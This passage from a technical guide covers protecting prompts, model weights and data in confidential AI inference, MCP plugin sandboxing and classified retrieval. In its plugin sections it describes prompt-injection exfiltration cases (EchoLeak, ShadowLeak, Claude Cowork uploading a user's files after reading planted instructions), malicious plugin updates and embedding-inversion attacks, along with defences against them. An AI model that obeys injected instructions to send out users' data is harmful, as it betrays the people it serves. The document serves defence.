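Even a cautious team has little reason to start with confidential mode, because it would hide prompts from administrators who are allowed to read them. It would also add a lot of work, since the team would have to approve new measurements at every update. In a survey that VentureBeat cites, 84% of respondents had trouble validating attestation.

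### When the starting point changes

Renting the machine changes the tier only if the cloud provider is not allowed to read the prompts. In that case, the insurer needs a CVM with a confidential GPU. Otherwise, the same container can run in a rented virtual machine with a whole GPU.

To keep prompts from its own administrators, an organisation must also deny them control of the key broker. Someone who can edit the list of approved measurements can approve an altered model server that copies every prompt, and the broker will then release the keys to it. NVIDIA says confidential computing doesn't protect against a compromised key-release administrator, and its design gives that role no access to the cluster by default. A hospital could put its security or compliance office in charge of the broker and leave the servers to IT.

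Departments can usually share a model server if the gateway keeps their permissions and chat histories apart, although a shared KV cache can leak information through timing. A model fine-tuned on one department's documents can repeat parts of them to anyone who asks, so only that department should be able to use it. If the rules forbid any sharing, each department can have its own model server on a separate MIG instance or GPU, with its own storage.

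### Protecting prompts and protecting weights

A supplier that lets the insurer run its proprietary model worries instead that the insurer might copy the weights. Pattern Labs (now Irregular) and Anthropic treat this as a separate problem from protecting prompts. They distinguish the model owner, the data owner and the service provider that runs the hardware, and assume that none trusts the others. A system can protect the data, the model or both.

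| Arrangement | What needs a TEE | Whom it keeps out |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model on the insurer's own servers | Nothing, unless administrators may not read prompts | The insurer's administrators, if so |
| Open-weight model on rented servers | Prompts and answers | The cloud provider |
| Supplier's model on the insurer's own servers | Weights | The insurer |
| Supplier's model on rented servers | Both | The cloud provider, and the insurer as far as the weights are concerned |

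A buyer can't tell from the words "runs in a TEE" whether a product protects the weights, the prompts or both. If the provider decrypts prompts at its gateway and forwards them to the TEE, it can read every prompt, even though the weights may be safe. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* therefore calls for mutual attestation, in which the model owner checks the environment before releasing the weights and the data owner checks it before sending a prompt.

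Both also depend on the program inside the TEE, which has to handle the weights and prompts in readable form. Pattern Labs and Anthropic want every party to be able to audit the program's source code. They also recommend a reproducible build, in which each party compiles the program and confirms that it gets the same file. NVIDIA considers signed and measured software with agreed network paths enough in most cases, but accepts that code handling regulated data may need a source review. Medical letters are regulated data, so the insurer should ask for that review. It should also block the supplier's program from accessing the internet, so that hidden code can't easily send prompts back to the supplier.

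The model owner must then decide where to keep the key to the weights. The cloud provider's key service is convenient, but the model owner has to trust the provider. Anyone who takes over the model owner's administrator account can also edit the access policy and decrypt the weights. A key service on the model owner's own machine avoids this, but the model owner has to build it securely and get the attestation checks right. The key service can also run inside the TEE. Pattern Labs and Anthropic read a RAND study of weight security as effectively requiring this for models that well-resourced states might try to steal.

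According to their summary, RAND also wants TEEs for such models to resist physical attacks. Intel and AMD exclude those attacks from their guarantees, so today's CVMs seem to fall short.

Wherever the key is kept, the model owner has to withdraw approval from old versions of the program. Otherwise an attacker can start a retired version with a known flaw, let it pass attestation and use the flaw to steal the weights.

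### Two ways to include the GPU

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two ways to add an accelerator, such as a GPU, to the design. In the first, the accelerator has its own isolation, encryption and attestation. In the second, the system attaches an accelerator without these features to a TEE on the CPU.

With native support, the simplest version lets only the accelerator decrypt the data, while the CPU passes along ciphertext. This isn't easy with current model servers because they do so much work on the CPU, including splitting text into tokens and scheduling requests. NVIDIA's confidential GPUs use the other version, in which a TEE on the CPU and one on the GPU exchange encrypted data.

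In the bridged design, the CPU or hypervisor reserves the accelerator for the TEE, or the TEE is the whole virtual machine, including the accelerator. Data travels unencrypted between the CPU and accelerator, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this design is "not airtight".

| Design | Whom the model owner and data owner must trust with their secrets |
|---|---|
| Native, accelerator only | The accelerator's maker |
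| Native, CPU and accelerator | The makers of both chips |
| Bridged | The CPU's maker, the accelerator's maker, and whoever controls the hypervisor and can reach the link |

All three designs also require trust in the program inside the boundary. The last row usually includes the cloud provider, so a bridged design is a poor choice for keeping that provider out. It makes more sense when the provider has restricted its own staff's access and an outside firm has checked the restrictions. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give AWS's Nitro system as an example.

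### Confidential inference in use

Cohere, a Canadian AI company, added confidential inference to its Model Vault service in September 2026. Each customer gets a dedicated deployment of a Cohere model on a CVM and confidential GPU. According to Cohere's *Security Model*, neither Cohere, the cloud provider nor the cluster's control software can read prompts or answers. The customer's software checks the attestation result, then encrypts each prompt so that only the TEE can decrypt it.

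Cohere acknowledges remaining risks, including side channels, traffic patterns and attacks that need "deep physical access". Its examples of physical attacks, power analysis and invasive chip probing, sound like laboratory work. But the interposer used in the TEE.fail physical attack cost under $1,000, so a customer should ask who has access to the server room.

*Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) reports that Cohere charged nothing extra at launch and planned to publish its full serving software so that auditors could confirm it doesn't log or export data. *Security Model* describes the container images as open source. Before relying on this, a customer should build the published code and compare the result with the attestation report.

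Other suppliers are bringing their models to the customer's hardware. In May 2026 NVIDIA announced a preview of Google's Gemini 3.0 on Dell servers, with SpaceXAI's models to follow, and said confidential computing protects the weights and the customer's data. Dell's *A Partnership Made for Data Control* stresses that the customer keeps control over where data is kept, network policies and security. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* gives another example, from Deepgram and Fortanix, which keep speech-model weights and audio encrypted during use on customers' premises.

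Buyers often can't check such promises. *OpenPcc* (2026) criticises Google's Private AI Compute because its closed design makes the guarantees hard to verify, and offers an open research design for confidential model serving as an alternative. The security company OPAQUE has proposed a Weight Custody Manifest, an open format that ties a model's weights to approved hardware. But its public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of evidence from real chips, according to *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026).

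A model owner may also want to read prompts to detect misuse. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) describes Anthropic's 30-day retention policy for business customers using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. OpenAI was testing a system that would report a narrow safety signal without exposing the prompts. An organisation may therefore have to choose between accepting some retention to use the strongest models and running a weaker model itself.

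### Fitting a 70-billion-parameter model

Suppose the insurer chooses an open model with 70 billion parameters. The weights take 140 GB at 16 bits per parameter and 70 GB at 8 bits. If the model has 80 layers, 8 key-value heads per layer and 128 numbers per head, and stores its KV cache at 16 bits, each token needs:

2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes, or 320 KiB

A conversation of 8,000 tokens, enough for a long medical letter and the relevant policy text, then takes about 2.6 GB. Sizing guides can get this badly wrong. VMware's figure for Llama 3 8B is about four times too high, apparently because VMware counted all 32 attention heads instead of the 8 that store keys and values. The same mistake would make the estimate for this model eight times too high.

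The table leaves 10% of GPU memory for the model server's libraries and temporary results.

| GPUs | KV cache with 8-bit weights | Conversations at once | KV cache with 16-bit weights | Conversations at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One H100 (80 GB) | 2 GB | None | Does not fit | None |
| One RTX Pro 6000 (96 GB) | 16 GB | 6 | Does not fit | None |
| One H200 (141 GB) | 57 GB | 21 | Does not fit | None |
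| One B200 (180 GB) | 92 GB | 35 | 22 GB | 8 |
| Two H100s | 74 GB | 28 | 4 GB | 1 |
| Four H100s | 218 GB | 83 | 148 GB | 56 |

An H200 can technically hold the 16-bit weights, but only 1 GB would remain for everything else.

Two H100s would serve the insurer well at 8 bits without confidential mode. In confidential mode, a CVM on Hopper takes either one GPU or all eight in the server, so the insurer would have to rent eight to use two. At an assumed price of $3 per GPU per hour, that raises the yearly bill from about $53,000 to $210,000. The insurer could run four copies of the model in that CVM, but the extra copies help only if it has enough users.

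A single H200 with 8-bit weights avoids the problem and would cost about $26,000 a year at the same assumed price. A B200 has more memory and can also run the 16-bit version. A CVM on Blackwell can use a smaller group of GPUs, but a single GPU is simpler to attest and avoids communication delays between GPUs. The insurer should first check the 8-bit model's answers on its own claims, because lower precision can make the model somewhat less accurate.

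A model too large for one server may have no option for confidential computing. NVIDIA's *Sizing and Performance* treats multi-server inference as out of scope on platforms that lack confidential support for it.

### How prompts leak while the boundary holds

Suppose the insurer's confidential model server passes attestation and the cloud provider can't read its memory. An engineer investigating strange answers turns on full request logging and forgets to turn it off. The server now sends every medical letter to an ordinary logging service, where the provider or any administrator with access can read it. If the logging option is in a settings file that the CVM doesn't measure, the attestation report stays the same.

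Security tools can do this too. *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026), a Chinese-language account of the Dragos findings, reports that monitoring software at the AI company MiniMax copied web addresses from prompts into security logs and automatically visited some of them. Some of these requests carried the zero-retention label. A private web address can be as sensitive as a password if anyone who has it can open the page. The account adds that MiniMax has since disabled the mechanism on the affected routes and deleted the logged addresses.

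Crashes can also leak data. When a program fails, the operating system can save its memory to a file for debugging, called a crash dump, which may contain prompts and decryption keys. Memory encryption doesn't protect the dump if the CVM writes it to an unencrypted disk or uploads it to a crash-reporting service. The insurer should turn off crash dumps in production or encrypt them inside the CVM before they leave it.

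Error reports often include the request that caused the error. NVIDIA's *Appendix C. Component Responsibilities and Interfaces* limits monitoring to details such as the type of error, a request number and the component involved, and excludes prompts, responses, keys and model data. This makes some faults harder to diagnose, but engineers can reproduce many of them with invented letters.

Backups can expose both prompts and weights. A nightly copy of the chat database may go to storage that the cloud provider can read. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that an insecure backup of the weights can defeat the measures protecting them. For especially sensitive models, they suggest destroying the unencrypted originals after encrypting them. Even an encrypted copy is worth guarding, since a thief can keep it until the key leaks or someone breaks the encryption.

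The insurer can test for all of these leaks before real letters arrive. It sends the assistant an invented letter containing a unique phrase and a fake cloud key, causes an error and a crash, and waits for the nightly backup. Then it searches the logs, crash files, monitoring system and a restored backup for the phrase. The search covers only the places the team thought of, but the fake key can raise an alarm months later if someone finds it elsewhere and tries to use it.

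## Letting third-party plugins work on sensitive data

The insurer's HR department wants to use a supplier's plugin that checks the monthly payroll for mistakes. The plugin downloads current tax and pension rates from the supplier's website, compares each employee's pay with them, and lists payslips that look wrong. It is an MCP server, which is a program that offers tools to a model through the Model Context Protocol, a standard Anthropic introduced in 2024.

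The plugin may attack the machine it runs on or steal the salaries it reads, and the machine's operator may read the salaries too. The insurer needs a sandbox with its own kernel and limits on outbound traffic to guard against the plugin, and a TEE to guard against the operator. If it distrusts the plugin's supplier and must also keep salaries from its cloud provider, it needs all three protections.

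### The payroll plugin under four arrangements

In the simplest arrangement, the plugin runs in an ordinary container with an open internet connection and the payroll database's password in its settings. A malicious update could use the password to copy the whole payroll, including bank details the plugin never needed, and send it anywhere. If the machine had an unpatched kernel flaw, the update could also take over the other workloads. An intruder who controls the host could read the password from the container's memory and copy the payroll.

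Putting the same container in an attested CVM stops the host from reading the password or the salaries, except through a side-channel or physical attack. A malicious update can still steal as much of the payroll as before. The insurer has to approve the update's new measurement before the key broker releases any keys, but that helps only if the person approving it spots the malicious line. Some plugins also download part of their code while running, which *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, lists as a weakness. The measurement may not cover that code.

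The insurer could instead run the plugin in a sandbox inside the CVM. gVisor suits this because it doesn't have to start another virtual machine. The sandbox gives the plugin this month's payroll file and lets it connect only to the supplier's rates site. *Protecting Confidentiality, Privacy and Integrity in Collaborative Learning* (2024) explains that the extra layer is necessary because Confidential Containers, a system for running containers in CVMs, assumes that the code inside will not leak data.

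A sandbox inside a TEE also has to stop the plugin and the host from working together. *Ryoan* (Hunt, Zhu and colleagues, 2017) points out that malicious code can signal to the host through the pattern of its requests. For example, the plugin could reveal a salary of £43,000 by asking the host for 43 bytes. In Ryoan's design, the plugin reads all its input first and then loses access to the network, storage and the host's operating system. The sandbox pads or cuts the output to a length that depends only on the size of the input, and resets the plugin after each request, but data can still leak through processor caches.

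The sandbox itself can have flaws. *Characterizing Trust Boundary Vulnerabilities in TEE Containers* (2025) found that the code checkers in some research sandboxes failed to inspect one type of jump between instructions, which could let a malicious program take over the TEE.

In the last arrangement, the plugin runs in a microVM without the database password. A separate service, the credential broker, looks up pay records on the plugin's behalf, and an allowlist limits the plugin's outbound connections to the rates site. A malicious update then gets only the fields the broker returns. An intruder on the host can read those fields in the plugin's memory. If the broker runs on the same machine, the intruder can also take the password and copy the whole database, so the broker should run on a separate machine that other people administer.

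| Arrangement | What a malicious update can obtain | What a compromised host can obtain |
|---|---|---|
| Container only | The whole payroll, and other workloads' data if the kernel has a flaw | The password and the whole payroll |
| TEE only | The whole payroll | Timing and traffic patterns, unless a hardware attack succeeds |
| Sandbox inside a TEE | This month's file, if it can get the data out through the rates site or signal to the host | As for TEE only, plus anything the plugin signals |
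| Sandbox with a credential broker and an allowlist | The fields the broker returns, if it can get them out through the rates site | The same fields, plus the whole payroll if it also hosts the broker |

If the cloud provider is allowed to see salaries, the last arrangement is the best place to start, because it reduces the data the plugin could steal. Otherwise, the insurer can keep the broker and the allowlist and move both the broker and the plugin's sandbox into CVMs.

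### How a credential broker works

A credential broker never hands over the password, unlike a key broker, which hands over decryption keys. Suppose an HR clerk asks the assistant why an employee's pay fell in March.

1. The plugin asks for that employee's February and March pay. It sends a token that works only with the broker and only for this session.
2. The agent platform checks its policy. May this clerk see this employee's pay? May this plugin read pay records? Does the request cover one employee or four thousand?
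3. The broker takes the database password from a vault, adds it to the request and sends the request to the payroll system. All of this happens outside the sandbox.
4. The broker removes everything from the reply except hours, gross pay, tax code and pension rate, and replaces the employee's name with a random reference.
5. The plugin receives those fields and works out an answer. The platform matches the reference to the employee and shows the answer to the clerk.

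Several companies already sell the credential part of this. In Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, a proxy exchanges a session token for the real credential and makes the call. Microsoft's *Security Overview* describes an Azure management agent that runs tools in its own microVM, while a proxy adds a short-lived token for each tool call. The conversation history can still contain excerpts from tool results, so the insurer also has to decide who may read old chats.

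Docker's *Manage credentials* describes a sandbox that holds a placeholder instead of the real key. A proxy on the host inserts the real key only in requests to approved sites. A service might repeat the key in an error message, so for some types of credential Docker also searches replies and masks any key it finds. Docker warns that this can miss a key that comes back in pieces.

A product may protect some credentials and expose others, so a buyer should ask about each one. VentureBeat reported that the preview of NVIDIA's NemoClaw kept the keys for AI models outside the sandbox but put tokens for services such as Slack inside it, where hostile code could read them.

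The insurer will probably have to write the rules for steps 2 and 4 itself, because only it knows which fields the check needs. Even with those rules, a plugin that checks the whole payroll will see every salary each month, but it doesn't need the names or bank details.

### Data leaving through a permitted destination

An outbound allowlist controls where data goes but not what it contains. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026), a benchmark of MCP-style systems, found that permissions the platform grants for each call have the same limit and can't detect a secret inside an ordinary request to an approved site.

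EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), the email attack on Microsoft's Copilot, got past an allowlist. Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* (2025) reports that the attacker's email contained instructions disguised as ordinary business text. When an employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot put internal data into the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's application tried to load the image automatically, which would have sent the data to the attacker.

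Microsoft's allowlist blocked images from unknown sites, but it permitted a Microsoft Teams service that fetches web pages to make previews. The attack routed the image request through that service, which passed the data on.

Aim Security found the flaw and reported it privately, and Microsoft fixed it on its servers in May 2025, a month before the details became public. Microsoft knew of no attacks on customers. It rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

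Anthropic had a similar problem with Claude Cowork, its desktop assistant. *How we contain Claude across products* explains that Cowork's allowlist had to include Anthropic's own servers. An outside researcher planted a file containing hidden instructions and the key to another Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's files to that account, which the allowlist permitted because the files went to an approved server. Anthropic fixed this with a proxy that accepts only the session's own token. It now regards each approved site as a "capability grant", since approving a site permits everything a program can do there.

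The closest test to the payroll case comes from Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues (2026), in *Signed, Sealed, Leaked*. They built a tool that extracts text from scanned documents by sending them to an approved service. It worked as advertised but also kept a salary sheet from one call and added it to the next request, which should have contained only an invoice. Meta's MCPGuard-Dynamic, which restricts a tool's files and connections from inside the Linux kernel, did not stop this in any of its seven configurations. With its kernel controls on, it blocked a direct transfer to an unapproved address every time. Across 91 generated variants of malicious tools, an allowlist stopped all 71 that sent data to an attacker's site but none of the 20 that used an approved site.

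The payroll plugin's approved site belongs to the supplier, so the allowlist offers almost no protection if the supplier turns malicious or someone breaks into its servers. The insurer can solve this by downloading the tax and pension rates itself and giving them to the plugin as a file. The plugin then needs no network connection except to the broker.

Some plugins need to contact an outside service while handling private data. For these, Aun and colleagues propose germline execution. For every call, the platform starts fresh copies of the plugin from a process that has never held user data. Each copy receives only the data that its destination may see, and the platform discards the copy afterwards. The copy that contacts the text-extraction service would receive the invoice but not the salary sheet. Simply restarting the plugin for every call would also erase a salary sheet kept from an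 earlier one, but it wouldn't separate the two documents when a single call involves both.

The researchers detected no leaks in 153 attack runs with this method, while the other defences they tested leaked in 5.9% to 74.5% of runs. Calls that needed a single copy took 10 to 49 milliseconds. The method is still a research prototype for Python plugins, and its guarantee does not cover leaks through timing. A team can still apply the same idea by hand if it splits a plugin into one part that reads private data and another that uses the internet.

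### Malicious updates

A plugin that passes every test today can change in its next version. postmark-mcp, a plugin for sending email, worked properly for 15 versions. The security firm Koi discovered that version 1.0.16 added one line that copied every email to the plugin's developer, who had taken the code from a genuine project of the same name. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails*, a Koi researcher estimates that the change affected about 300 organisations, based on a guess that a fifth of those who downloaded the plugin were using it. Deleting the plugin from the public package registry did not remove it from machines where it was already installed.

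An allowlist probably wouldn't have helped either. The extra line added a hidden recipient to emails the plugin was already sending, so the copies would have left through the approved email service.

Pinning is a more useful defence against harmful updates than a digital signature, which proves only who published an update. The insurer stores a hash of the version it has reviewed, refuses any other, and reads the changes before it approves a new one. It should also pin the description that tells the model how to use the plugin, since an attacker can hide instructions there. MCP has no built-in check for such changes, according to *MCP-38*. Pinning delays security fixes, but the delay is easier to accept for a plugin that holds no passwords and has no internet connection.

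### AgentBound and AttestMCP

A company can't assume that an assistant's sandbox also contains its plugins. Anthropic moved locally installed MCP servers out of Cowork's virtual machine because they were hard to audit there and some had to work with other programs on the computer. It now treats them like any other software a user installs and lets administrators decide which ones to allow.

*AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) runs such plugins in a sandbox. Each plugin comes with a manifest listing what it needs, such as reading files or using the network. When the plugin starts, the user approves particular folders and sites, and a Docker container blocks everything else. In the paper's evaluation, a language model wrote manifests for 296 popular MCP servers. The reported accuracy of 80.9% is based on only 21 developers, of whom 17 accepted their manifest and 4 rejected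 it. About three-quarters of the 96 developers contacted didn't reply.

As a second check, the researchers wrote manifests by hand for 48 servers, and the generated manifests matched these on 96.5% of individual permissions. Most of the differences were permissions missing from the generated manifests, which would stop part of a plugin from working but wouldn't expose data.

In tests with malicious servers, AgentBound stopped one from stealing a private login key and another from secretly switching from Google Maps to an attacker's address. It couldn't stop attacks that stayed within the permissions. For example, a clock plugin's description contained instructions for the model to redirect cryptocurrency payments made through a different plugin. The sandbox added 0.3 to 0.6 milliseconds to each operation and up to about 0.4 seconds to start-up.

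AgentBound slows plugins so little that speed is no reason to run them without a sandbox, but the insurer should change two things. AgentBound relies on the shared kernel, so the insurer should run each outside plugin under its own kernel with the same permissions. AgentBound also installs the plugin before it turns on the network limits, and many packages can run scripts during installation, so the insurer should install the plugin in advance on a machine without payroll data.

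AttestMCP addresses a different danger: a plugin can steal data it was never given. A malicious plugin might reply with instructions for the model to fetch bank details through another plugin and pass them on. AttestMCP gives each plugin's server a signed certificate listing the kinds of features it may use, authenticates every message, and asks the user before data moves from one server to another. Despite its name, it checks signed certificates rather than hardware reports from a TEE.

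In *Breaking the Protocol*, Maloyan and Namiot (2026) ran 847 attack scenarios on five MCP servers. AttestMCP cut the attacks' success rate from 52.8% to 12.4% and added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per message, or 2.4 with certificates cached. They used models from 2024, such as GPT-4o, so attacks on current models probably succeed less often, with or without AttestMCP.

Their results for attacks that spread between servers are harder to interpret. They report that 8.7% of these attacks succeeded with AttestMCP, the same as when they blocked all data flow between servers. Blocking it reduced the share of tasks completed from 94.2% to 61.8%. Asking the user, which is AttestMCP's default, allowed 87.4% of tasks to be completed but let 31.7% of attacks succeed. A buyer should therefore not expect the 8.7% attack success rate and the 87.4% completion rate together.

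The test also assumed that users read each request carefully, but Anthropic found that users of Claude Code, its programming assistant, approved about 93% of permission requests. AttestMCP also doesn't protect against a server with a valid certificate that starts returning malicious content, which is much of what the insurer fears from the payroll plugin.

A simpler precaution is to load fewer plugins. In Maloyan and Namiot's tests without AttestMCP, attacks succeeded 47.8% of the time when the malicious server was the only one connected and 78.3% when five servers were connected. The insurer can give payroll its own session with no other plugins available.

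### Plugins on the supplier's machines

Some suppliers run their plugins only on their own machines, where the insurer can't sandbox or pin the code and the supplier can change it at any time. Anthropic advises trying a remote plugin with fake data first, and treating it as untrusted unless it is in a directory that someone reviews continually. A trial can reveal careless behaviour, but a dishonest supplier can behave well until it receives the real payroll data.

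The insurer's network monitoring won't detect what happens on the supplier's servers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes a related case, ShadowLeak, in which an email with hidden instructions could make ChatGPT's research agent send data from a user's Gmail inbox to an outsider. The request carrying the data left from ChatGPT's servers, so the user's employer might have had no record of it. OpenAI fixed the flaw in 2025.

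The insurer can control what data it sends. The broker can remove names and bank details before a request leaves, as it does for a local plugin. The remaining figures may still identify some people, since it isn't hard to guess who has the highest salary.

If the supplier ran its plugin in a TEE, the insurer could also use attestation to check before each session that the approved version was running, and to rule out casual snooping by the supplier's cloud provider. The insurer would still have to review the code to know whether the plugin stores salaries or sends them elsewhere, and many suppliers won't show their code to customers.

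The design by Hunt and colleagues avoids that problem. The customer attests the sandbox, whose code anyone can inspect, and the sandbox prevents the supplier's secret code from keeping or sending the data. This would suit a payroll check, because the plugin needs only the records and a table of rates. But Forough and colleagues place external tools outside the attested boundary in their model of an agent, and they found no established system that protects an agent's work from end to end, so the insurer is unlikely to find a payroll supplier that offers this today.

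Signed identity documents are easier to adopt. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) proposes that a server publish a signed document, which the assistant checks before it connects. The assistant can then use only the tools on that server that its owner has approved. Metere developed the design to let an agent use Google's Gmail, Calendar and Drive servers. The design would protect the insurer from an impostor or an unapproved tool, but not from an approved supplier that misuses payroll data. If the supplier also sells a version the insurer can run itself, that version is the better choice for payroll, even though the insurer then has to maintain the sandbox.

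## Retrieving from classified documents

The payroll plugin handled one kind of data for one group of readers, but a classified archive holds many kinds of data, and few readers may see all of it. Suppose an analyst in a US defence procurement office asks an assistant why a new radar is a year late. The answer is in contracts, test reports and intelligence assessments that weren't in the model's training data. The assistant uses retrieval-augmented generation, which means it searches the office's documents and gives the model the most relevant passages along with the question.

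### How retrieval works and what it leaves behind

1. A program splits each document into chunks, usually a few paragraphs long.
2. An embedding model turns each chunk into an embedding, a list of perhaps 1,536 numbers. Passages with similar meanings get similar lists.
3. A vector database stores the embeddings in an index, with the text of the chunks and labels such as each document's classification.
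4. When the analyst asks a question, the embedding model converts it in the same way, and the database finds the chunks with the closest embeddings, often the top ten.
5. The model server puts those chunks in front of the question, and the model writes an answer from them.

The closest chunk is usually the one with the highest cosine similarity to the question. For a question *q* and a chunk *d*, this is (*q* · *d*) / (|*q*| |*d*|). It is 1 when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction and close to 0 when they have little in common.

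Each step leaves copies of classified content behind.

| Copy | Where it is | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Text chunks | Vector database and its backups | Until someone deletes them |
| Embeddings | The same database, or a separate search service | Until someone deletes them |
| KV cache of retrieved chunks | GPU memory, or CPU memory and disk if the server moves it there | Until the server needs the space or restarts |
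| Questions, retrieved chunks and errors | Logs | As long as the office keeps its logs |
| Answers | Chat history, and any document the analyst pastes them into | Often for years |

Deleting the original document does not remove these copies. If an official raises a test report from Secret to Top Secret, someone has to find its chunks, its embeddings and every saved answer that used it. The office therefore needs a record of which chunks went into each answer, and that record is also sensitive.

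### Recovering text from embeddings

An attacker who steals an embedding can sometimes turn it back into text, but teams are often less careful with embeddings than with documents because a list of numbers looks meaningless. Elaasar and Lopes tested this risk in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (2026) using vec2text, an attack Morris and colleagues published in 2023. The attacker runs a large collection of public text through the same embedding model and uses the results to train a neural network to guess a text from its embedding. The attacker then has the network guess the text behind the stolen embedding, embeds that guess, and compares the two embeddings. A second network uses the difference to correct the guess, and the process repeats.

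In its strongest setting, the 2023 attack recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly. Elaasar and Lopes tried it on newer commercial models. They used 800 texts per category, each 60 to 80 characters long, and allowed up to five corrections per text. The table gives the share of texts it recovered exactly, ignoring capital letters and surrounding spaces.

| Embedding model | Health-related instructions | General instructions |
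|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small | 47.4% | 24.5% |
| Mistral's mistral-embed | 31.6% | 18.5% |
| GTR-base, an older open model | 14.8% | 11.1% |

Training the attack on OpenAI's model took about 62 hours on five workstation GPUs, which is well within the means of a foreign intelligence service.

These texts were much shorter than a typical chunk, and recovering several paragraphs word for word should be harder. The health questions may have been easy to recover because many begin with stock phrases such as "What are the symptoms of". Elaasar and Lopes didn't measure how often the attack recovered names or numbers, which are probably what a spy would want most. But a spy can test a guess without recovering the exact text. Someone who suspects that the radar fails in heavy rain can embed that sentence and check whether any stolen embedding is close to it.

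Keeping the embedding model private helps a little. According to *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026), every reconstruction attack it reviews needs either access to the embedding model or a set of leaked texts with their embeddings. But anyone can download an open-weight embedding model, so an office that uses one can't count on this defence.

Adding random noise to the embeddings isn't reliable either. *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (2026) describes an attack that learns to remove the noise using only noisy embeddings.

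The office should therefore protect an index as strictly as the most sensitive document in it. *Identification and Markings*, in the US Code of Federal Regulations, similarly requires a disk to carry the marking of the most highly classified information on it. The rules don't mention embeddings, but a disk from which someone can recover Secret text is best treated as Secret.

### Levels, need-to-know and the Bell-LaPadula rules

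The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets three classification levels according to the harm a leak could reasonably be expected to cause: Confidential for damage to national security, Secret for serious damage and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage. A clearance sets the highest level its holder may see. Cryptosmith's *MLS Introduction* explains that someone cleared for Confidential material has no more right to see a Secret document than a member of the public.

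To read a classified document, a person must have a clearance, have signed a non-disclosure agreement, and need the information for their work, a condition called need-to-know. For example, an analyst with a Top Secret clearance who works on radars has no right to browse submarine reports. For some documents, an agency must also get consent from the agency that wrote them before passing them on.

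In the 1970s David Bell and Leonard LaPadula, at MITRE, turned these ideas into rules that a computer could enforce. Each program runs at a level *L* and with a set of compartments *C*, such as "radar" or "submarines", and each document has a level and compartments too. For a program *p* and a document *d*:

- *p* may read *d* only if *L*(*p*) ≥ *L*(*d*) and *C*(*p*) includes all of *C*(*d*). This is the rule against reading up.
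- *p* may write to *d* only if *L*(*d*) ≥ *L*(*p*) and *C*(*d*) includes all of *C*(*p*). This is the rule against writing down.

A program that runs at Secret with the radar compartment can read a Confidential radar contract. It can't read a Top Secret radar assessment or a Secret submarine report, and it can't save anything in a Confidential folder.

The rule against writing down guards against the analyst's software. A cleared analyst could still remember a secret and type it elsewhere, but without the rule, a tampered program running with the analyst's access could copy Secret files somewhere less protected without the analyst noticing. Prompt injection poses the same danger, and the rule contains it without anyone having to detect the injected instructions.

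Under these rules, an assistant that has read a Secret chunk can write only at Secret or above, even if its answer seems harmless. Asking the model to leave out the secret parts doesn't change this, because the rules treat the model as untrusted software.

### What US rules require of the system

An official has to approve a system before it may hold classified data, a step long known as accreditation and now usually called authorization. The *Cloud Service Provider SRG* (2025), a security guide from the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), describes the Pentagon's two-step process for commercial clouds. First, DISA assesses the cloud service and gives it a provisional authorization for a certain kind of data. Then an official responsible for the particular system, here the procurement office's assistant, decides whether to accept the remaining risk. The provider's authorization therefore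 doesn't cover systems that customers build on its service.

The kinds of data are called impact levels. There are four, and the numbers 1 and 3 are not in use.

| Impact level | Data | Separation from other customers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Public and low-sensitivity unclassified information | No extra Pentagon requirement beyond the civilian federal baseline |
| 4 | Unclassified information that the law or policy protects | Strong virtual separation |
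| 5 | More sensitive unclassified information, including national security systems | Physical separation from customers outside the federal government |
| 6 | Classified information up to Secret | As for level 5, on dedicated infrastructure in a building approved for classified work |

At level 6, the cloud must be a closed environment with its own management systems. Users reach it through the Pentagon's Secret network or another approved private connection. The procurement office can't send Secret chunks to a public embedding service, so both the embedding model and the language model have to run inside the closed environment. The Pentagon already uses commercial models for classified work, and *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) describes its plan to change suppliers. The office can keep its index if it changes only the language model,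 but if it changes the embedding model, it has to embed every document again because different models' embeddings aren't comparable.

In a level 6 cloud, DISA accepts virtual separation between federal customers, so virtual machines can separate two Secret projects, but not a Secret project from a commercial customer. GPUs are part of the infrastructure, so an office shouldn't run workloads from two levels on MIG instances of one GPU. Researchers have already shown a covert channel between such instances. DISA's *Cloud Computing Mission Owner SRG Overview* (2025) excludes systems above Secret, which follow other rules.

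Moving data between classification levels requires a cross-domain solution, a device or service that checks what passes between two networks. The Department of Defense's *Cross Domain (CD) Policy* (2015) normally requires an office to choose one from an approved list. If nothing on the list is suitable, the office can propose a modified product or a new technology, which needs its own security assessment. In either case, the Pentagon's risk committee decides whether to allow that particular connection. According to CSIAC (2024), a Pentagon-sponsored information centre, a National Security Agency (NSA) office runs the testing programme and sets design requirements under the name "Raise the Bar".

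Moving data up to a more classified network is much easier to approve than moving it down to a less classified one. A one-way link can carry unclassified manuals into a Secret network with no path back. On the way down, a filter can check a table of coordinates against a fixed format, but it can't reliably tell whether a paragraph paraphrases a secret. An answer that has to move down will therefore usually need a human reviewer.

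France has a similar classification system with fewer levels. In 2021 it replaced its three levels with two, Secret and Très Secret. An official must authorise each computer system before it handles classified information, and the products that protect it need approval from ANSSI. ANSSI has advised customers not to rely on a confidential virtual machine (CVM) against a hostile provider, so a French ministry would have trouble arguing that a CVM alone is enough.

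### Can a TEE separate two levels?

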